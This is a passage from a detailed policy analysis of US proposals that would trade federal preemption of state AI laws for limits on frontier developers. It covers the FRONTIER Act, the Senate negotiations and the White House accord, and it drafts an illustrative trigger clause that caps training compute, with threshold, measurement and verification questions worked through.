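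A waiver is harder to defend as voluntary when a company was under more pressure to sign it. Under the original offer, a company that refuses stays under state laws it can tolerate, so accepting is a real choice. If refusal brings a total ban on large training runs, companies may sign more quickly, but Congress may have more trouble enforcing their waivers. Congress can reduce this problem by limiting the waivers to what inspection and enforcement of the training limit require.

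Congress should also say what happens to preemption if a court strikes down the limit. In *Carter Coal*, the justices threw out the price rules along with the labor rules, although Congress had written that each part of the act should survive without the others. With the AI statute, a court might strike down the limit but keep preemption, which would free developers from both state law and the limit they had accepted in exchange. If the statute ended preemption whenever the limit became unenforceable, developers could not gain by successfully challenging it in court.

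## AI proposals that trade relief from state law for limits on developers

No published AI bill takes effect only when developers accept limits as a group. The federal bills impose duties on developers whether or not they agree. Under the arrangements that depend on consent, each company decides separately, so one company's refusal does not affect the others. The table lists the main bargains. Two of them, the SB 53 clause and the EU code, are already law or in use.

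| Proposal | What a developer gives | What it gets | What waits for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, March 2025 | Voluntary model reviews and data sharing | Relief from state law and some liability | That company's relief |
| California's SB 813, 2025 version | Certification by a private body | A stronger defense in injury lawsuits | That company's defense |
| Federal-equivalence clause in California's SB 53 | Compliance with a federal reporting rule | Freedom from California's separate reporting rule | That company's switch |
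| EU code of practice | Detailed safety commitments | An easier way to show compliance with EU law | That company's use of the code |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Three years without state rules on AI development | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus exposure to emergency orders | Relief from state rules in three areas | Nothing |
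| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care, and government power to block releases | Relief from state AI laws | Nothing reported, but no text is public |

These proposals mostly require developers to publish information, hire auditors and report accidents. None of them caps the computation used in training, the limit that the five companies would accept under the invented statute.

### Offers that a company can accept alone

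OpenAI made its 2025 request in a submission to the Trump administration, which was preparing a national AI plan. It described a partnership between the federal government and the private sector in which companies would take part "on a purely voluntary and optional basis," according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*. A company that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing office, review its models would be exempt from "state based regulations that focus on frontier model security," Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told the same publication that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff."

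It is unclear how much relief OpenAI wanted. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* quotes a request for relief from all 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced so far that year. States were considering measures on subjects as varied as deepfakes and bias, so this is much broader than relief from rules on frontier security. Either way, a company would give up little in return. It would share information and cooperate with a review, but nothing in the reported terms obliged it to fix what the reviewers found or to hold back a dangerous model.

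State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, in its 2025 form, offered California developers a stronger defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage if a private organization approved by the state certified their AI models. Developers would still have to obey every state regulation, so the bill resembles the preemption bargain only in rewarding companies that volunteer for outside scrutiny.

In SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, California itself offers developers a small version of the preemption bargain. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats it as meeting the state's reporting rule as long as it follows that standard. The declaration is binding: a developer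 that then breaks the federal standard violates California law, and the state attorney general can enforce it. The arrangement covers only incident reports, and each developer decides whether to take part.

The European Union's AI Act uses consent in a similar way. It requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them, and developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detailed guidance. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the act, while others have to show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither decision delayed the law or excused the company from it. The act lets the European Commission impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher,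 with that power scheduled to begin in August 2026.

A developer that refuses to sign the EU code therefore gains only the freedom to prove its compliance in another way. The printer makers' agreement placed no duties on companies that refused to sign. The EU avoided that weakness by passing the law first. American developers that signed the code also showed that they can accept fairly detailed safety commitments, at least when the alternative is to work out on their own how to comply with a binding law.

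### What the House bills ask of developers

Republicans in Congress first tried to give AI companies relief from state law with no limits in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. It didn't want a new federal body to write AI rules, and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). In a related bill, Senator Marsha Blackburn offered protections for children, creators and conservative speech to win votes for preemption.

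On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required companies with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan, disclose risk assessments before releasing a model, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Each violation could cost a company up to $1 million per day. In return, the bill would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

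Developers would have given up less than this list suggests, because state laws already require most of it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the California, New York and Illinois laws and finds that the core duties are closely matched. The draft would have given developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. California has the same deadlines, but New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours. The draft's main addition was federal licensing of auditors. The comparison does not describe any step that would require developers' consent.

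Under the draft, the audit and transparency duties and the preemption of state law would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A shared expiry date is sensible for any trade of this kind, since developers could not keep their relief after their duties had lapsed.

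Commentators disagreed about which state laws the draft would displace. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave laws like Illinois's alone. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three frontier laws, and Trahan's office agreed that the federal government would take over the subject those laws cover. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that her office also named a California law on disclosing training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content, as laws the draft would displace. The draft would therefore have reached state laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

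The sponsors split the package into 11 bills because a single bill might have had to pass through eight committees. The safety provisions became the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
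|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Give a licensed verification organization continuing access to assess the company's safety |

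The bill counts the computation used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Five signatories to the invented statute might disagree about how to measure computation, and this rule would settle part of that dispute. The bill does not mention the computation used to generate training data, so they could still argue about whether to count it.

For the top tier, a verification organization would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found that disaster may be imminent, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then order the developer to stop training, releasing or internally using the model. A first order could last up to 45 days and a later one up to 90. Each renewal would require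 a new finding by the secretary. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

An emergency order would bind a developer's affiliates and anyone who took over its business. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover new models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. Covering affiliates would stop a company from signing a limit and then moving its best work to an affiliate that did not sign. Congress can write such terms into law without the companies' consent, which weakens one of the better arguments for seeking it.

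This section would also benefit developers by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. In June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the release of some of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to withhold another, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favors stronger AI safety rules. Companies that have dealt with such improvised requests may value written procedures, deadlines and a hearing at least as much as relief from state law.

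### Section 9(b), from ceiling to floor

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from acting to "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases of AI. Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no expiry date.

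The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit, because California could argue that SB 53 was in force before Congress acted and so imposes nothing new. The sponsors clearly did not intend that result, since Trahan's summary names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. But judges apply the text that Congress passed. Congress could avoid the argument by deleting "new" from the clause.

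The relief also covers far more companies than the duties do. For section 9, the bill defines an artificial intelligence developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A company whose largest model used slightly less than 10^26 operations would be exempt from state rules in the three areas and have no duties under the federal tiers. This is the sixth developer's free-riding problem on a larger scale. The mismatch may also be a constitutional weakness if, as Fu and Phillips-Robins argue, Congress has to regulate the companies it exempts from state law.

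The bill might also leave a gap of up to a year in which a state could not enforce its own framework rules and no federal ones applied. Section 9 has no separate start date, so preemption would begin when the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year to publish their safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements. Congress created the same kind of gap for food labels in 2016. It could prevent this one by delaying preemption until the federal duties apply.

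On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a new summary under which section 9(b) would become floor preemption. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures when developers use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

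A floor removes most of the relief from state law that developers would have received under the July text. Suppose federal law gave them 15 days to report an incident and Illinois required a report within 72 hours. Under the July text they could take the 15 days, but under a floor they would have to meet the Illinois deadline. A floor displaces only weaker state laws, which a company that obeys the federal law usually satisfies already, so it might save developers only some duplicate paperwork. The revised bill is therefore close to an ordinary mandate. Congress can pass it without developers' consent, but it would give them little reason to sign an agreement.

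### The Senate negotiations

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September 2026 that would override state AI laws. It would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. This account comes from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and other people familiar with the talks.

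The negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could rule out a condition that developers consent, but the reported terms would work without one. The senators disagreed over who should test the models and how much power the government should have, and Klobuchar wanted any deal to make developers work with government experts. This proposal comes closest of all the federal proposals to exchanging broad preemption for a real limit on developers. A developer would risk losing the right to sell a finished model, which is a much heavier burden than publishing a safety plan.

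### Promises that developers have already made

No bill would require developers to accept limits together, so the closest substitutes are the promises they have made on their own. A CFIUS mitigation agreement is a useful standard for judging those promises because it includes specific duties, outside checks and penalties.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Nvidia is better known for selling the chips that the others train on than for developing AI models, so the signatories are close to the list that a five-developer statute would need.

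The accord's commitments are worded fairly strongly. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company is to "implement robust internal controls," "empower an internal team" to check them, work with an outside auditor, and "designate an independent committee" of its board to oversee the process. The companies also say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it.

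Under the accord, each company decides for itself whether its controls are "robust," and it can empower a team without letting that team stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord also sets no limit on training, so a company could keep every promise in it and train a model of any size.

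No agency is responsible for enforcing the accord either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that lied about having an outside auditor might still face legal action, since the Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive claims to consumers, and investors can sue a listed company for false statements. The statement would have to be specific enough to be false. "We have an independent auditor" might qualify, but "our controls are robust" probably would not.

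Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework it writes for itself, to halt development if its safeguards were inadequate for the risks. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, which said Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's new policy no longer requires a pause when several companies are close together, which is a serious loss because that is when a pause matters most. But the reasoning behind the change supports a collective trigger, which would let a company promise to pause only if its rivals were bound to do the same. A statute could make that condition public and enforce every company's promise at once, while the new policy binds only Anthropic and lets it judge its own lead.

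State law gives promises like these some legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company had put a promise to pause into the framework it published under that law, California could have enforced it. This protection is limited because a company may keep a separate framework for internal use, as Zvi Mowshowitz found Anthropic does, and may change its published framework if it explains the change within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act has the same 30-day rule, but it would at least let federal officials set minimum requirements that a company could not remove by revising its framework.

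Most recently, in September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Anthropic's $1 billion contract with Accenture makes its commitment firmer than a public statement, because Accenture can sue if Anthropic breaks the contract. But the public cannot sue, and the two companies can normally agree to change the contract. Altman's pledge is weaker still, because its content depends on what Anthropic does.

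The verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act would do similar work with legal backing. They could see unredacted records at any time, and federal and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties if a developer broke the rules. To get a license, each organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. A consulting firm with a billion-dollar contract from one developer might find that difficult, although the bill lets developers pay their auditors.

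| Promise | What it commits a company to | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody directly |
| Anthropic's pause policy since February 2026 | No pause when the company lacks a significant lead | Nobody directly |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Access for outside staff | The parties to the contract |
| A framework published under SB 53 | Whatever the company wrote, until it changes the text | California's attorney general |

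None of these would satisfy the trigger in the five-developer statute. ARI contends that all three top developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within the past two years. Whether or not that is fair to all three, permanently displacing state law in exchange for promises that companies could revise in a month would be a poor trade. Congress could use the accord as a starting text but would have to replace "robust" with measurable duties, name an enforcer, and add a limit on developers.

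### Who wants the bargain

In OpenAI's 2025 request, Lehane proposed relief for companies that volunteered, but by September 2026 he was asking Congress for mandatory national rules. Anthropic's chief executive also prefers rules that bind every American frontier developer. The two companies most willing to discuss limits in public are therefore not asking for a law that depends on their consent. The six signatories of the accord went less far, jointly saying only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

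Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The three state laws require them, at least in part. Developers who support these duties may still reject a cap on training, which would be a much greater burden.

Trade groups mainly want relief from state law. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed the June draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association has campaigned for a single national standard. It also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The association's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government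 about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Most of the companies it represents do not train frontier models and would gain little from a bill that displaced only state rules on catastrophic risk. That may explain why the association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act. A deal that satisfied frontier developers could still leave the rest of the industry lobbying for broader preemption.

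State lawmakers of both parties object to losing their powers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter in June against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court." According to the Future of Privacy Forum, one way this could happen is through disputes over state laws that do not separate development from use, as many do not. For example, a chatbot law that required a company to change how it trained its model might count as regulating either one.

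Utah Republican Doug Fiefia signed the letter. The White House had called his own frontier AI bill "unfixable" in February 2026, and the bill died in the state senate after clearing a House committee without dissent. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one. His win suggests that a Republican can oppose the administration on state AI rules without losing Republican voters, although many other issues affect a local primary.

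Safety and consumer groups disagree about whether to make such a trade. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft would give up state protections "for nothing in return." That is an overstatement, since the draft would have required twice-yearly audits by licensed organizations, which no state yet required. But her complaint that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" was accurate. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attempt but still wanted states to lead.

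ARI would accept preemption if Congress established mandatory standards set by the government, testing before release, and a legal procedure for stopping dangerous models. It thinks states should keep all their authority until Congress "enacts and implements" a strong framework of this kind. This proposal also makes preemption conditional, but the condition depends on federal action, so developers could neither satisfy nor block it. A statute could combine the two conditions, so that state law gave way only after the companies had signed and federal inspectors had begun work.

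### After the November elections

In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in their vote. When Democrats take control in January 2027, Cruz will lose the chair of the committee handling the Senate bill.

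The FRONTIER Act had made little progress by then. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two committees in July. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the new one, where Trahan can offer her version to a friendlier majority. By December 1 she was considering going ahead without Obernolte.

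The elections made broad preemption less likely. Even before the vote, the Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI had said that the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Democrats also gained governorships and state legislatures, so they have less reason to give up state power. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members, but agreement that AI needs rules may not produce a bill quickly. Incoming committee chairs are already resisting a proposed select committee on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions.

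State politics could make relief from state law more valuable to developers just as Congress becomes less willing to grant it. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. If some of these states cap training or require approval before release, a developer may accept more limits in return for a single national rule.

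Democrats also lack the votes to make AI law alone. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and, with every member voting, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Trump has signed an accord that asks companies to adopt controls and audits, but he has rejected calls to slow development. A bill that made the accord's four commitments enforceable would be the hardest for him to veto, since he and six companies have already endorsed them. A training limit has no such endorsement, and developers' advance acceptance of one would help more in Congress than their acceptance of any other part of the bargain.

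## A worked trigger clause for frontier AI, tested on hard cases

Drafters who want an AI law to take effect only after developers jointly accept limits have no bill to copy, so they would have to build a trigger from other precedents. The table gives an illustrative clause in plain words. It keeps the basic trade in the five-developer statute, but it covers a class of developers and attaches heavier consequences to refusal.

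| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Covered developers | Every company that, with its affiliates, has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and was using computing capacity equal to at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips on the last December 31 before enactment |
| Limit | An accepting developer shall not spend more than 10^27 operations on one model without the Secretary of Commerce's approval, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of training data |
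| Form of acceptance | The chief executive signs the agreement printed in the statute, without changes. It binds affiliates and successors worldwide, admits inspectors, and lets the government sue in federal court |
| Threshold | Developers with at least 90 percent of covered developers' capacity on that December 31 |
| Deadline | 90 days after enactment. The Secretary publishes each developer's share by day 30 |
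| Certifying official | If enough developers have accepted, the Secretary shall publish an in-effect finding within 14 days of the deadline |
| Relief | From the finding, state laws on catastrophic AI risk stop applying to accepting developers and to nobody else |
| Fallback | If too few accept, state laws stay in force. From day 180, no covered developer may exceed the limit, and the Secretary cannot approve exceptions |
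| Off-ramps | A developer may leave on four months' notice if the Secretary finds that an outsider has exceeded the limit, or does not answer a request for that finding within 30 days. State law then applies to it again. The agreement and the relief both end after three years |

### Why these terms

The clause defines a class of developers, as Illinois does, because a list of names would soon go out of date. The capacity test leaves out companies too small to come near the limit, which might otherwise refuse to hold back larger rivals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calculates computation by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, an assumed but plausible figure, 100,000 H100s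 would need about five months to reach 10^27 operations.

Researchers disagree widely about where to set a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which cap training, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest cap, although DeepSeek had already used about four times as many operations to train R1. The clause uses the highest cap because developers would not accept a much stricter one in exchange for relief from today's state laws.

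Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the White House accord lacks penalties and a supervising agency, so the signed agreement has to supply both. On December 3, 2026, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and said they "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Both dates are useful, but a court cannot enforce the January date because the signatories only said they would aim to meet it. The clause follows EPA's example by including the exact text that each company must sign.

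The clause allows 104 days from enactment to the finding, about four weeks more than EPA took. EPA called its finding a nationally applicable final action, which under the Clean Air Act sends challenges to a single appeals court. EPA also said the finding was not a "rule" that Congress could cancel under its fast-track review law. An AI statute should settle both points in its text.

Only developers that accept the limits get relief, to discourage free-riding. The relief covers only state laws on catastrophic risk, and Congress could borrow a definition from the June 2026 House draft. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft counted a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human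 oversight. The clause includes a fallback ban because Connecticut's labeling law cost food companies nothing while it was dormant.

California accepted a permanent water cap in return for a permanent dam. A developer's benefits would not last as long, so the clause has off-ramps like those in the clean-car program. The four-month notice period comes from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which recommends it because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center. Members would therefore have some time to respond if an outsider started building, though an outsider that rented an existing data center could move faster. Finke also warns that developers who expect a fixed-term limit to lapse can spend the term preparing to expand, so Congress should decide on renewal well before the three years end.

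### Choosing the threshold

Suppose six developers have 30, 25, 20, 12, 8 and 5 percent of the capacity. A developer can block the rule alone if its share is larger than the share the threshold allows to stay outside.

| Threshold | Who can block it alone | Most capacity that can stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| All six | All six | None |
| At least 90 percent | The four largest | 8 percent |
| At least 80 percent | The two largest | 20 percent |
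| At least 70 percent | Nobody | 30 percent |

Under a threshold of "at least 80 percent," the developer with 20 percent has no veto, because the other five have exactly 80. If the statute said "more than 80 percent," that developer would have a veto. Small developers can also block the rule together. Under a 90 percent threshold, the two smallest can do so because they have 13 percent between them.

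Lowering the threshold makes the rule easier to start but lets more of the industry stay outside it. At 80 percent, the rule can take effect without the third-largest developer, or without the fourth and fifth together. At 70 percent, it can take effect without the largest. If the six developers had 6 million H100s between them, roughly what the five largest US developers had at the end of 2025, even the developer with 8 percent could reach 10^27 operations in about a month. The share of capacity covered therefore measures how much of the industry has accepted the limit, but not whether the outsiders can do serious harm. The clause uses 90 percent because that leaves out at most one of these six developers, and neither of the two smallest can block the rule alone.

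### Measuring the shares

The real shares are close to the invented ones, but much less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five US developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. The last column is calculated from its central estimates.

| Developer | Central estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90 percent interval | Share of the five |
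|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

SpaceXAI's share is 10.04 percent before rounding, so under a 90 percent threshold each of the five would have a veto. But SpaceXAI's veto depends on how the Secretary counts Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models, which Microsoft has run for its own customers. Counting this use could raise OpenAI's total by up to roughly 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An increase of that size would lower SpaceXAI's share to 9.4 percent, and it would lose its veto because of a decision about another company's cloud contract.

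The date used to measure compute shares matters as much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes SpaceXAI's 2026 agreement to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Applying that lease to the December figures would cut SpaceXAI's share to 5 percent and raise Anthropic's to 24 percent, enough for a veto under an 80 percent threshold. The clause uses a date before enactment so that nobody can gain a veto by signing a lease.

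Congress also has to decide whether to count the computing capacity that developers use or the capacity they own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. If the statute counted ownership, cloud companies could veto a limit on their customers.

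Outside estimates are too rough for a legal threshold. Epoch AI based its figure for Anthropic mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic's power capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. The Secretary would need sworn reports from developers and their cloud providers, and the statute would need rules for counting rented chips, chips a parent company uses for other work, and models that run on someone else's cloud.

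### Checking that developers obey

Enforcing the limit is harder than measuring the shares. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK had all relied on developers' self-reported computing figures, with no independent technical check. Auditors must verify that the declared training runs stayed under the limit, that the declared data centers ran nothing else, and that the developer has no undeclared data centers.

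*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors enough non-public information to check claims such as a training-compute figure. The auditors could also repeat part of a declared training run in a data center that both sides trust, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses. If the results match, the run probably happened as the developer described.

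To show that no other large run took place, a developer can account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how the declared workloads should add up to the data centers' total capacity. Larger fleets require more complete accounting. At 40 percent of peak speed, OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about 10^28 operations in 90 days, or ten times the limit. To rule out one hidden run over the limit in that period, auditors would have to account for over 90 percent of the fleet's work. If the fleet quadrupled, as it did in 2025, they would need to account for about 98 percent.

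Current methods might not achieve that against a developer trying to cheat. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on deliberately disguised training. Meters built into chips would be more reliable, but they could take 18 months to four years to develop, and it could take another four years before enough chips had them. During this three-year agreement, auditors would have to rely mainly on billing records, logs and inspections.

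A developer's computing use is easier to check when it rents from a cloud company, because auditors can compare the cloud company's records of what OpenAI or Anthropic used with the developer's own. Google and Meta run much of their AI work in their own data centers, where inspectors would need direct access. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers report each customer's use twice a year and share information so that a customer cannot hide a large total by splitting it among them. Half of OpenAI's fleet could reach the limit in about 17 days, so reports twice a year would be too slow, and the agreement should require monthly reports and advance notice of large runs.

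Undeclared data centers remain the weakest point. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to check for undeclared work on a declared cluster, but does not cover undeclared clusters. Power use and heat can reveal a large site, but not whether its chips are training an AI model or simulating the climate.

### A large developer refuses

If the 30 percent developer refuses, the other five have only 70 percent and the rule does not take effect. State law stays in force, and on day 180 the ban applies to all six developers, including the five that signed. If the refuser is already ahead, it may be content to have everyone stop at the same limit.

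Congress could add a second route, as it did for the Colorado River compact. The five willing developers would have 30 days to put the agreement into effect among themselves, and the ban would apply only to the sixth. Only those five could then seek approval for larger runs and get relief from state law. The same ban should cover the 8 percent developer if it refuses and the rule takes effect without it, since it would face no training limit under the original clause.

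This repair makes the limit mandatory for anyone who refuses it, so it needs as many votes as a mandate would. Signatories could also argue more convincingly that they did not waive their rights voluntarily. The threshold loses most of its purpose, because each developer now has a reason to sign regardless of what the others do.

### Everyone accepts a limit that constrains nobody

If no developer planned to use 10^27 operations on a model, they would all happily sign, and the clause would displace state law for all of them without restricting anything they intended to do. The largest developers have enough chips to exceed the limit, but they also need those chips for experiments and customers, so their capacity alone does not show whether they plan to exceed it.

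Congress could set the limit at 10^27 operations or twice the largest run that any covered developer had completed by the measurement date, whichever is lower. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, although its data on recent models are limited. At that rate, a limit of twice the largest run would constrain the leading developer within about six months. The Secretary would have to verify the size of a past run, and developers would want more in return for accepting a limit that would soon restrict them.

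Even a strict limit on computation weakens as developers find ways to get more from the same amount. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a limit because of better data and algorithms. The statute could lower the limit each year on a published schedule, so developers would know before signing how far it would fall. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. That would be much more intrusive, and American researchers would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech.

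### New and foreign developers

A company that reaches the frontier a year after the start is not a covered developer, because it did not have enough capacity on the measurement date. It stays under state law but can train above the limit. Once it does, every signatory can ask to leave, so a single newcomer could end the agreement.

The Secretary could update the list of covered developers every six months without recalculating the original threshold. Each new developer would have 90 days to accept, and the fallback ban would apply to any that refused. This would be less fair to newcomers, which would have had no part in deciding whether the rule started and would face a ban that their older rivals had avoided together. They would at least get the same agreement and the same relief.

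A foreign developer may sign to keep its access to American customers and data centers, but a Chinese company that needs neither has little reason to. If that company exceeds the limit, the off-ramp lets developers that signed leave, but only once the Secretary finds that it did, possibly from secret intelligence. A low standard of proof would let developers leave on weak evidence, while a high one could keep them bound by the limit as a rival moves ahead, and they would want more before signing. As a compromise, the Secretary could temporarily raise the limit for everyone, which would keep the inspections in place but give up some of the restraint.

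### Mergers and training abroad

If the 12 percent developer accepts and then merges with the 8 percent developer that refused, the merged company is bound, because the agreement covers successors and affiliates. The refuser could avoid this by buying only a partly trained model instead of merging. If the model's training has already used 9 × 10^26 operations, the buyer could double that without breaking any promise, since it never signed. Congress could require the seller to transfer the limit and the running count of operations with the model. Buyers would then pay less for such models, and auditors would have to trace how each one was trained.

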